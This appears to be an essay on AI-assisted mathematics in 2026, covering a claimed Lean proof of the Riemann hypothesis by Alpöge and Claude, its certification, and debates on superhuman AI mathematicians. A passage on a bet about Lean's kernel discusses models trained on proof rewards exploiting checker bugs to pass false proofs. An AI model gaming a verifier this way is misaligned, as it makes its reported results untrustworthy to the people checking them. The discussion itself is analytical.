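The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where the sum has no value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All its other zeros have a real part between 0 and 1. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann thought very likely in 1859, is that this real part is always 1/2. The points with real part 1/2 form the critical line.

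The zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. If we add log p for each power of a prime p up to X, the total stays close to X as X grows. For X = 10, the powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the total is log 2520, or about 7.8. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the total always differs from X by at most a fixed multiple of √X(log X)².

In August 2026 Anthropic published what an unreleased version of Claude had produced when asked to prove the hypothesis. According to Claude's paper, Jarred Sumner had posed the problem and guided the investigation. The attempt failed, and Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the problem was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

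But the attempt had a valuable by-product. In *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, Claude proved that at least two thirds of the zeros in question lie on the critical line and are simple, meaning not repeated, up from the previous record of 5/12. Hugh Montgomery had reached two thirds in 1973 only by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, which he needed to make certain terms positive. Claude replaced the assumption with an inequality from linear algebra. This is real progress but not a partial proof of the hypothesis, because even a proof that covered 100 percent of the zeros in this statistical sense could leave infinitely many exceptions.

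Anthropic published an annotated record of the August run, in which Claude wrote mathematics in plain text and used scripts to test its ideas. Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings. According to Anthropic, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another of the company's mathematicians, then studied them while Claude and another employee, Eric Easley, wrote a Lean version. Lean therefore seems to have been used after the discovery, as a second check alongside the human review.

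### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Three months later Alpöge and Claude had a proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's timeline, which runs from 6 October, the day of OpenAI's large release, to 16 November. The timeline starts with one of OpenAI's results, containing a determinant that Alpöge recognized as related to an older argument by Sergei Stepanov.

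Stepanov's argument applies to a setting where polynomials over a finite number system take the place of whole numbers, and where the hypothesis was proved long ago. To bound the number N of solutions to an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero M times over at every solution. For example, (x − 1)² is zero twice over at 1, because its derivative is zero there too. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros counted this way, so NM ≤ d. This means N is at most d/M, a bound that gets sharper as the multiplicity M increases for a given d.

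Nobody can differentiate whole numbers, so they offer no obvious multiplicity. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions. An operation called a theta lift produces one such function from another, and each lift substitutes for one unit of multiplicity. For a sum over the prime powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge picked out this suggestion as the one that would astonish other mathematicians.

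Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the hypothesis and had learned the tools he thought it might need. He combined two ideas from a simpler setting and steered the work towards the right analogue of it. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says he has little mastery of some of the theory in the final argument, and he relied on Claude's summaries to describe those parts.

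In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) concludes that current AI could not have found the proof alone. He quotes Szegedy's remark that Alpöge had "made all the right (life) choices at the right time". Marcus is right that Alpöge did more than give the problem to an AI and wait. But one successful collaboration cannot show that the human contribution was necessary, especially as OpenAI's single-prompt results had appeared only weeks before.

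### Whether Lean steered the search

The strategy came from mathematical prose. Alpöge describes the early milestones as determinants, analogies and choices of which sum to study, none of which requires a proof assistant. Much less is known about how the strategy became a finished proof.

In the Fermat project, Claude took 11 days to write 13 million lines of Lean. At that pace, the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof would have taken about two weeks, but only four days passed between the last entry on the timeline and publication. Unless Anthropic used far more agents this time, Claude probably began the Lean version while it was still working out the argument. Lean would then have exposed false lemmas early enough to change the proof, as it did for Fermat's Last Theorem, and guided at least the last part of the search.

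This is an inference from two numbers. Anthropic does not seem to have published a record of the November sessions like the one from August, and such a record would settle the matter. It also has not disclosed whether the model was trained on Lean rewards.

| Result | Reward in training | Guide during the search | Check of the finished proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof at the 2024 olympiad | Yes | Yes | Yes |
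| Erdős problem 728 | Yes for Aristotle, unknown for GPT-5.2 Pro | Not for the main idea | Yes |
| Jacobian conjecture | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, but a person can check it by hand |
| Two thirds of the zeta zeros | Unknown | Apparently not | Yes, alongside human review |
| Navier–Stokes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Riemann hypothesis | Unknown | Not for the strategy, probably for the details | Yes, and Lean was the only form published |

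AlphaProof is the only system in the table for which formal mathematics is known to have done all three jobs, and the problems it solved were competition problems. Filling in the unknowns in the other rows could still support Szegedy's prediction.

### Certifying 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 175,187 Lean files, with a short letter and no paper. He had mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and Marcus was among those who took the figure seriously. Le Fil IA reported in *« C'était une blague »* (2026) that Alpöge said on 23 November the figure had been a joke. He also conceded that the code was full of rubbish but pointed out that it compiled.

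Kevin Buzzard had coincidentally published a guide to judging such releases eight days earlier. It sets out four questions, which Torres (2026) lists in the newsletter issue *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Volunteers answered all four within a day. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

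| Buzzard's question | What the volunteers did |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | Used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib |
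| Does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers examined the exported proof |

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough for a person to check. It says that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because ζ is undefined there, but Lean must still give it a value, since every function in Lean has a value everywhere. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project behind this part of Mathlib. People wrote the statement well before anybody had a proof, so nobody could have worded it to fit one.

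Some of the checks guard against tricks that a reader of the statement would miss. Someone could tamper with the library by changing the definition of ζ or adding the hypothesis itself as an axiom. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He then exported the proof as a 62-gigabyte data file, which contains no program that could interfere with a checker. An independent kernel called nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on a large computer. Another checker reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files, but accepted those too once Sutherland raised the limit.

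In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) of the University of Waterloo reported four further checks that found no errors. The theorems he and Sutherland checked also include the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Both men ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the company's AI helped check its own proof. The scripts and files are public and other people repeated the work, so the result does not depend on trusting the agent.

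On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, published a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of 300,000. The shorter one proves the same five theorems as the original 17 million lines. Rubinstein checked it the next day, and six kernels accepted it after a five-hour run. As Alpöge had predicted in his letter, massive simplifications followed quickly.

*AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (VentureBeat, 2026) noted that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as open. The listing reflects the pace of peer review rather than any doubt raised by formal checking.

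### More proofs than referees

Without Lean, mathematicians might have taken years to accept or reject the same proof. On the same day, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a second proposed proof of the generalized hypothesis, which allows a direct comparison. Alessandro Masullo had written its 940 pages without AI, and Torres reports that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. By then the first proof, which was far longer and which no person had read in full, was close to certification.

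Human refereeing cannot keep up with the volume either. In the second round of First Proof, thirty specialists refereed at most forty proofs. At that ratio, OpenAI's October release would have needed nearly three hundred specialists. Readers can also miss subtle mistakes, as OpenAI did in one of its own First Proof solutions. Lean's kernel automatically rejects any proof with a gap, so it would not accept the appeals to "standard arguments" that some of the proofs made.

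Mathematicians have therefore begun to wait for Lean verification before announcing results. When Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster published their work on fluids in September, they held back another result because its Lean verification had not finished. Szegedy had expected checking old and new papers to be the first use of autoformalization. By the autumn of 2026, people were relying on such checks to decide which new papers to take seriously. This part of his forecast has held up better than the learning system he designed.

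### Checked proofs of the wrong thing

The first of Buzzard's questions was easy to answer for the Riemann hypothesis because a formal statement of it already existed. Newer claims often need new definitions. When Anthropic published its proof that VP and VNP differ, it acknowledged in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether the Lean statements matched the mathematical claims, according to VentureBeat. On 12 November Buzzard pointed out that nobody had yet run his recommended tests on many of the results OpenAI released in October.

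A Lean proof can also be correct without verifying the written proof it accompanies. Torres summarizes an October study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper does not correspond to the proof in the paper. The theorem is still true, but a mathematician who studies the paper to learn why may be studying an unchecked argument. Alpöge avoided this problem by not publishing a written proof.

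### A bet on a bug in Lean

Bugs in the checkers became a practical concern in 2026. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that for many years people found very few serious bugs in Lean, until AI models became good at looking for them. One let through a fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which its discoverer used to publicize a company. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers, since a false proof would have to exploit a different bug in each. There are now 36. Williams (2026) therefore wrote in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if every program that accepted it had an unnoticed bug.

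Independent programs could still share a mistake if the logic they implement were flawed. Breitner's checker, con-leche, addresses this with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Breitner had finished con-leche shortly before the Riemann proof appeared, and the program checked the whole exported file in just over three minutes.

In September 2026 two specialists in formal verification publicly bet $256, payable to charity, on whether such defences will hold. The one who expects them to fail wins if somebody publishes, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof with a flaw that nobody notices for at least 48 hours. The proof must pass Comparator, the standard tool for matching a proof to its statement, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss it. The flaw can be a bug or a subtly wrong statement.

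He argues that laboratories have strong reason to reward models for proofs that Lean accepts, and that models trained on rewards tend to find ways to cheat. OpenAI has reported bugs to Lean's developers, and he wonders whether some were discovered when a model exploited them in training. If so, that would be evidence that formal rewards helped to make OpenAI's models, but nobody has confirmed that this happened.

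His opponent reviews code for Mathlib and agrees with much of this. He expects more bugs and expects some model to exploit one. But he thinks Lean programmers would notice in time, because an exploit needs unusual commands that are easy to search for and they can inspect the exported file without running untrusted code. He worries most about a small exploit inside an enormous proof. The Riemann proof was that kind of proof, and it has passed every check so far. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

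The bet also exposes a tension between using formal mathematics to train a model and using it to check the model's proofs. If a laboratory rewards a model for proofs that Lean's kernel accepts, training will favour any trick that gets a false proof past the kernel, and the kernel becomes a less reliable check on that model's work. Final checks are safer with programs that were not used in training.

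### A proof that nobody has read

Formal checking can verify a proof without explaining it. Torres reports that on the day of Alpöge's release, Terence Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had understood them. The first was a readable proof about fluids without viscosity, the second was a readable but incomplete proof about Navier–Stokes, and the third was the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean. Most mathematicians already expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so verification alone adds little. They had hoped that a proof would bring new ideas about the primes.

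Rubinstein immediately began extracting those ideas with help from Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini. His guide to the proof grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality about prime powers and two estimates that he takes from known theorems. He has reduced the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but has not proved it in the guide, and a reader still has to rely on the Lean code for all thirteen.

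## What critics asked, and whether the systems of 2026 fit the description

In *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023), the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich had imagined an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis much like Alpöge's and called it a nightmare. It would be a million lines long and incomprehensible, and people like him would spend the rest of their lives working out what it meant. He suspected that a clear and beautiful proof might be a nightmare too, because it would put him out of business.

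The actual proof was seventeen times as long as the one Kontorovich feared. In a footnote, he had also suggested that another AI might digest the proof and explain it. Rubinstein's AI-assisted guide is a start, but much work remains. A few days after the release, Buzzard told The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

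### Kontorovich's case for formal data

In 2023 Kontorovich considered an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis "distant science fiction". He thought the same of "Alien math", in which an AI would invent its own definitions and theorems faster than people could follow. He hoped, more modestly, for a chatbot that could take a question about a lemma, work back and forth with Lean, and return an explanation with a formal certificate.

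He gave three reasons for this plan, which he half-jokingly called conjectures. The first was that language models trained only on natural language would not reason reliably at the level of professional mathematicians. The second was that useful assistance would therefore probably have to come through proof assistants. The third was that the main obstacle was a shortage of formal mathematics, which he put at about 10 million data points, compared with the trillions used to train language models. People would never write a trillion lines of Lean by hand, so, citing Szegedy, he agreed that machines first had to learn to formalize known mathematics.

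Kontorovich supported the first conjecture by comparing proofs with music. A chorale that sounds 98 percent like Bach is a delight, but a proof that is 98 percent correct may be worthless, because the missing 2 percent can be as hard as the original problem. He was right about proofs, and some of the solutions submitted to First Proof failed in this way. But the comparison doesn't rule out a language model learning to get the last 2 percent right. DeepSeek's model reached olympiad level without Lean, though nobody outside the laboratories knows whether natural language was also enough for research.

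The third conjecture has done worse. Claude's formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis total 30 million lines, which is 0.003 percent of a trillion, and Claude was already very good at mathematics when it wrote them. The laboratories may have privately generated far more formal practice material. If they haven't, their models became strong researchers without the large amount of formal data that both Kontorovich and Szegedy thought they would need.

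### Which humans, and whose questions

In 2021, Michael Harris objected that Szegedy had not specified which humans his machine was supposed to equal. If "human level" means the level of a Fields medallist, Harris wrote in Silicon Reckoner, then nearly all human mathematicians fall short of it. His objection leaves open whether such a machine is possible.

Harris mentioned an older standard that avoids some of this vagueness. In 1983 a foundation set up by Edward Fredkin, a professor at MIT, offered $100,000 for a substantial theorem in which a computer had played a major role. The paper proving it had to be a natural candidate for one of the better journals, and for an American Mathematical Society prize or even a Fields Medal. This standard doesn't require anyone to define a level, because mathematicians judge the machine's work as they would judge a colleague's.

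AI appears to have met at least the first half of Fredkin's standard in May 2026, when OpenAI refuted the unit distance conjecture. Kucharski's *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* quotes the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, who said he would have recommended the paper with the refutation "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it to the Annals of Mathematics, perhaps the most respected journal in the subject.

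Harris also had a deeper objection, taken from the geometer William Thurston, who said in a 2007 lecture that people get interested in mathematics by talking to each other, and that the important things in the subject exist in communities of people doing so. On this view, a machine that answers every question put to it still does only part of what mathematicians do. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem did exchange ideas, but OpenAI had told them what to work on, whereas people in the communities Thurston described also come to care about a problem through conversation.

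Harris's colleague Jean-Michel Kantor turned this into a challenge by asking whether a computer could come up with the idea of the Poincaré conjecture, leaving aside its proof. He answered that it never could.

The history shows why he chose that example. Nineteenth-century mathematicians knew that the number of holes determines the shape of a closed, two-sided surface. A sphere has none and the surface of a doughnut has one. Henri Poincaré wondered whether similar counts, called Betti numbers, would determine shapes in three dimensions, and in 1892 he announced that they do not. He later claimed that they could at least identify the three-dimensional sphere, but in 1904 he found a counterexample. He only then asked whether a closed three-dimensional space must be a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. The question occupied mathematicians for a century, until Grigori Perelman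 proved that the answer is yes.

John Stillwell, who translated Poincaré, points out that Poincaré's mistakes helped him find the right question. Harris noted that machine learning also proceeds by correcting errors. He imagined an artificial topologist that would follow Poincaré around and read whatever he read, and joked that its first version would go only where Poincaré led it.

Nobody can fairly put Kantor's challenge to a current model, because all of them were trained on texts about the Poincaré conjecture. Harris saw the same difficulty in music. After DeepBach, a program trained on Bach's chorales, fooled 45 percent of composition students, Harris replied that producing more Bach from existing Bach is much easier than arriving at Bach from the music that came before him. A fair version of Kantor's test would need either a model trained only on texts written before 1904 or a machine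 to pose a new question that proved as important as the conjecture.

### What the doubters say now

In 2021, Kevin Buzzard and Jason Rute doubted that machines could read modern mathematics. By July 2026 Buzzard's doubts concerned only very long proofs, and OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes soon made them out of date. On 1 October he wrote on his blog Xena, in *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), that language models were "solving hard problems which humans could not". Jeremy Avigad recently complained that Math Inc's system got credit for work that people had prepared, but this disputes who did the work and no longer whether machines can do it.

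Theoretical computer scientists have moved in the same direction. In September, Reingold (2026) observed in *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning* that his colleagues had stopped saying that models are nice but "cannot do real math". In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026), a professor at the University of Toronto, wrote that AI systems, which could not reliably add two numbers three years earlier, were now resolving major open questions autonomously. He took as his premise that AI would soon be "robustly superhuman" at most or all aspects of mathematics, which implies that even an enthusiast did not think it had reached that level by mid-September.

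### Four tests of a superhuman mathematician

Whether AI has reached it since then depends on the test.

| Test | Where it comes from | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solves problems at least as well as the best people | Szegedy's forecasts | Passed |
| Reasons as well as the best people in most established fields | Szegedy's 2019 draft | Probably passed, but nobody seems to have measured it field by field |
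| Has proved more theorems than people have | Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton | Passed or failed, depending on which theorems count |
| Poses important questions and builds theories | Harris and Kantor | Not passed |

**Problem solving.** Between May and November, AI settled questions that the best specialists had been unable to answer for decades. On 4 December, Scott Aaronson introduced a guest post on his blog, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026), and referred to "our post-superhuman-theorem-prover world" as if nobody would dispute the description.

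Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counts two Millennium Prize Problems that people have claimed to solve with AI's help this year. Even if both claims hold, four of the seven problems remain open, including P versus NP, since Perelman had already solved one. These four are weak evidence that AI systems aren't superhuman mathematicians, because a superhuman mathematician only has to be better than people, and no person has solved them either.

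A better objection is that the systems relied on people. Alpöge steered Claude towards the right strategy for the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's staff moved agents and ideas between groups during the work on Navier–Stokes. Those two results could be credited to unusually productive partnerships, but OpenAI's October results, almost all from a single prompt, needed far less help. That month, the MIT mathematicians Etingof and Gerovitch wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that language models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help.

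A direct contest would be more convincing than a list of successes. The second round of First Proof came closest to one, but its results were mixed, and it tested only models that were public in June, before much stronger ones appeared.

**Breadth.** People specialize, so they can hardly compete on the test in Szegedy's 2019 draft. OpenAI's ten results in August came from several subfields, each of which usually takes years to master (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The October release was much larger. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) reports that its results ranged over number theory, logic and theoretical computer science. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal for work in probability and statistical physics, said that OpenAI had "annihilated my field of research".

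OpenAI and Anthropic also describe the models behind several of these results as general-purpose, which meets Szegedy's condition that a system engineered for one area should not count. But the models' breadth across mathematics has not been measured. The standard classification of mathematics has 63 main areas, so a literal test would use new questions from each to check whether the machine matches the best specialists in at least 32. A collection of solved problems can't replace that test, because it may include many problems from some areas and few from others.

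Arora's test, counting theorems, looks easier to apply, and it suits his view of what machines are good at. *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*, by the journalist Margaret Harris (2025), reports on a talk he gave in Heidelberg that September. Arora said that AI was better than people at Go because it was "basically tireless", and that mathematics was well suited to reinforcement learning because its answers are clearly right or wrong. He expected proof assistants to replace human checkers before long.

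Wolfram (2026) estimated on a livestream in April that people have published a few million proofs in the history of mathematics. By that measure, AI has contributed very little so far. OpenAI's October release adds about one result for every ten thousand of those proofs, and Sidley (2026) notes in *Crossed Wires* that some of the results are only partial solutions.

The Self-play Theorem Prover, a small research system, passed a million theorems in 2025, proving about 1.7 million of its own conjectures. Nobody called it superhuman, because most of its theorems were of no interest to anyone. A theorem count is meaningful only if someone first decides which theorems are worth counting. This is the problem of interestingness that made Szegedy give up on self-play in 2019.

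Mathematicians would probably run out of questions that lead to interesting theorems before they ran out of computing power. ChatGPT Pro averaged about three hours of thinking per result in OpenAI's October release. At that rate, a thousand copies running for a year could produce about three million results, given enough open problems of the same kind.

Some mathematicians reject theorem counts even as a measure of human mathematicians. David Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes his own second-best theorem as "shockingly easy to prove". Once the preliminaries were right, the proof took only a few pages, and he never submitted the paper to a journal. A tally of theorems would record one easy result or nothing. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems, proofs and refutations the countable part of mathematics, and considers them a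 residue of work whose product is human understanding.

In May 2026, mathematicians and AI researchers at a Stanford symposium roughly agreed that defining the right concepts, understanding why a proof works and deciding which questions matter were still human work, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026). A month later, an interviewee in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) said that the models "don't have broader agendas". In Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, the two writers said they had not seen AI develop a conceptually new theory or structure, though they guessed that it would do so "sooner rather than later".

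The autumn's proofs contain ideas that come closer. Claude's chain of theta lifts and the strange recursive code in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture were new constructions that astonished experts. But each was a means of solving a problem that people had posed. A construction becomes a theory when mathematicians can use it on other problems, and it is too early to tell whether they can do so with these two. No machine seems to have produced a question that mathematicians have taken up as they took up Poincaré's.

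### The race for high-ranking curves

One contest of 2026 shows both sides of this well. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and number theorists want to know which fractions x and y satisfy it. One solution is (3, 5), since 27 − 2 = 25. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at another solution, (129/100, 383/1000). Repeating this kind of construction produces every solution from the first one, so this curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting solutions, and so on. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily large, so people look for curves with record ranks.

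Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun held the record, with a curve of rank at least 29. Their search and its predecessors had taken years. In September 2026 Claude beat the record in days, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. On 17 October theHigherGeometer (2026) reported on Mastodon that Elkies and Klagsbrun had retaken the record with Samuel Li. Their new curve has rank at least 32, and its two large coefficients have 71 and 106 digits.

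Quanta Magazine reported on the contest in November in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. AI assisted the searches that raised the record from 29 to 32, so this was not simply a victory of people over machines. The searches relied on a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006. AI made it much faster, but did not replace it with a better one or settle whether ranks have a limit.

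The Fields medallist Peter Scholze complained that the new curves came without an explanation. The curve of rank 29 had a geometric one, but those of rank 30 and 31 came only as equations. "We didn't *learn* anything really", Scholze said, in a remark that Buzzard quotes. The new curves were a success for AI at problem solving, but they hardly count by the test that Harris and Kantor had in mind.

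### Szegedy and Wolfram on who sets the goals

Szegedy (2026) replied to such doubts in October. *Quo Vadis, Mathematics?* compares pure mathematicians to explorers of an unmapped jungle. They win the most admiration by climbing a difficult rock, which stands for proving a conjecture, although most rocks are interesting only as places to test climbing tools. Now companies have arrived in primitive aeroplanes and planted flags on the rocks. The explorers object that the planes can't reach the real mountains or map large areas, just as critics object that AI can't solve the hardest problems or build theories. Szegedy calls this a "static-thinking fallacy" because the explorers assume the aeroplanes will never improve.

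This is a convincing reply to anyone who says "never". In 2026, several careful statements about what AI could not do were out of date within months, including those by Buzzard and Google's Thang Luong about long proofs. But rapid progress on proofs doesn't guarantee progress on theories, which are much harder to reward in training because no kernel can check whether a definition is fruitful. Szegedy gives no separate reason in his essay to think that this obstacle will be overcome too.

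He is also unclear about how much machines could already do. He wrote that sceptics who say AI can't conjecture, theorize or explain are "describing last spring's models", which suggests that newer ones can. But in the next sentence he said the description would stop being true within months, which suggests it was still true. That prediction can be tested by the middle of 2027.

His essay is also surprisingly modest about his own forecast. Three days before OpenAI's large release and seven weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he called the planes very primitive, able to fly for less than half an hour, at low altitude and enormous cost. He would hardly have described them that way if he believed that the superhuman mathematician had already arrived.

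Stephen Wolfram took the opposite side in an essay on pure mathematics published five days before Szegedy's. He was losing patience with people who wanted to delegate mathematics to AI. He had heard the same talk in 1988, when he released Mathematica. The program took over the calculation of integrals, and mathematicians went on to harder things. He finds language models very useful for connecting results scattered across millions of papers, but he thinks great mathematics depends above all on its questions, which come from human imagination. According to 新智元, he argued that the goals of mathematics must, almost by definition, come from outside the system, specifically from humans.

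No evidence could count against Wolfram's argument, which is a weakness. If goals are human by definition, a machine that proposed a question as good as Poincaré's would not be setting a goal until people adopted it. Wolfram would then be right about who has the authority to decide what matters, but he would have said nothing about what machines can do. Kantor's challenge is more informative because a machine could meet it.

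The two men disagree less than their tone suggests. According to 新智元, Szegedy expects universities to reward three skills: choosing which terrain to explore, directing fleets of aeroplanes, and telling the world what they find. The first skill is setting goals, which he leaves to people, as he did in one passage of his 2019 draft.

Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, makes the same point more practically. He thinks people should decide what they want to happen to mathematics, instead of asking so passively what will happen to it. Aaronson says the post's theme is a "final stronghold" for human mathematicians, their power to decide what mathematics is interesting. This stronghold depends on people continuing to use that power, whatever machines become able to do.

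### Proof and understanding

Buzzard's essay of 1 October sorts mathematicians' reactions to the news into the first four stages of grief: denial, anger, bargaining and depression. His example of denial is the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members promise not to publish AI-generated results. Scholze, a member, has said that he will not use AI and will "die on that hill". Buzzard's example of bargaining is a committee of senior mathematicians that asked the laboratories to stop testing their unreleased models on advanced problems. For depression, he describes a doctoral student who was stuck on a lemma until ChatGPT proved it at the first attempt, and who then wondered what the point of it all was.

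Buzzard is excited about the future of his subject, but he defends his unhappy colleagues against the charge of moving the goalposts. He admits that a few years ago many mathematicians would have agreed that the biggest prizes go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. Now they say that the prizes reward understanding, which looks suspiciously convenient. Buzzard replies that experts have known for decades that a prize-winning result brings new understanding as well as a theorem. He cites Thurston's 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, which argued the point long before AI gave mathematicians a motive to do so.

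In *Knowledge Collapse*, a June 2026 essay in Boston Review, Michael Harris centres his case against superhuman mathematics on understanding. He begins with an argument that he says has been circulating among mathematicians. According to this argument, people said AI could never master Go, but AlphaZero did; Go is a game, and so is mathematics; therefore AI will master mathematics. Harris writes this out in logical symbols to show that it is invalid, because no premise states that what is true of one game is true of all games.

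He is right about the logic, but Szegedy never argued this way, since he thought mathematics was much harder than Go. The results since June don't depend on an analogy with games either.

Harris's second argument has lasted better. He accepts that a proof checker can guarantee an argument is valid. But he quotes the mathematician Yuri Manin's remark that a good proof is one "that makes us wiser", and writes that checkers do not do that on their own. Mathematicians raised the same complaint in the 1970s about the computer proof that four colours suffice for any map. Few doubted that the theorem was true, but part of the argument was hidden inside a computer.

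Harris considers the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture computing's most consequential contribution to mathematics. In the early 1960s, Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used a Cambridge computer with 5 kilobytes of memory to study the solutions of cubic equations. From the data it produced, they formulated the conjecture, a question about elliptic curves and their ranks that is still open and is now a Millennium Prize Problem.

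If understanding is the aim, a system can be superhuman at proving theorems and still leave most of the work undone. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result, refereeing it, and finding the right proof after the first one. Machines may become good at this too. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof already depends on them, although a person directs the work and will decide when the explanation is good enough.

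The public dispute has moved away from what AI can do. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a statement saying that AI companies harm mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark, and that the companies' goals are "severely misaligned" with those of mathematicians. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reported that more than 7,400 researchers endorsed it within days. Tao, who has worked with Google DeepMind and organized a workshop that OpenAI paid for, signed the statement.
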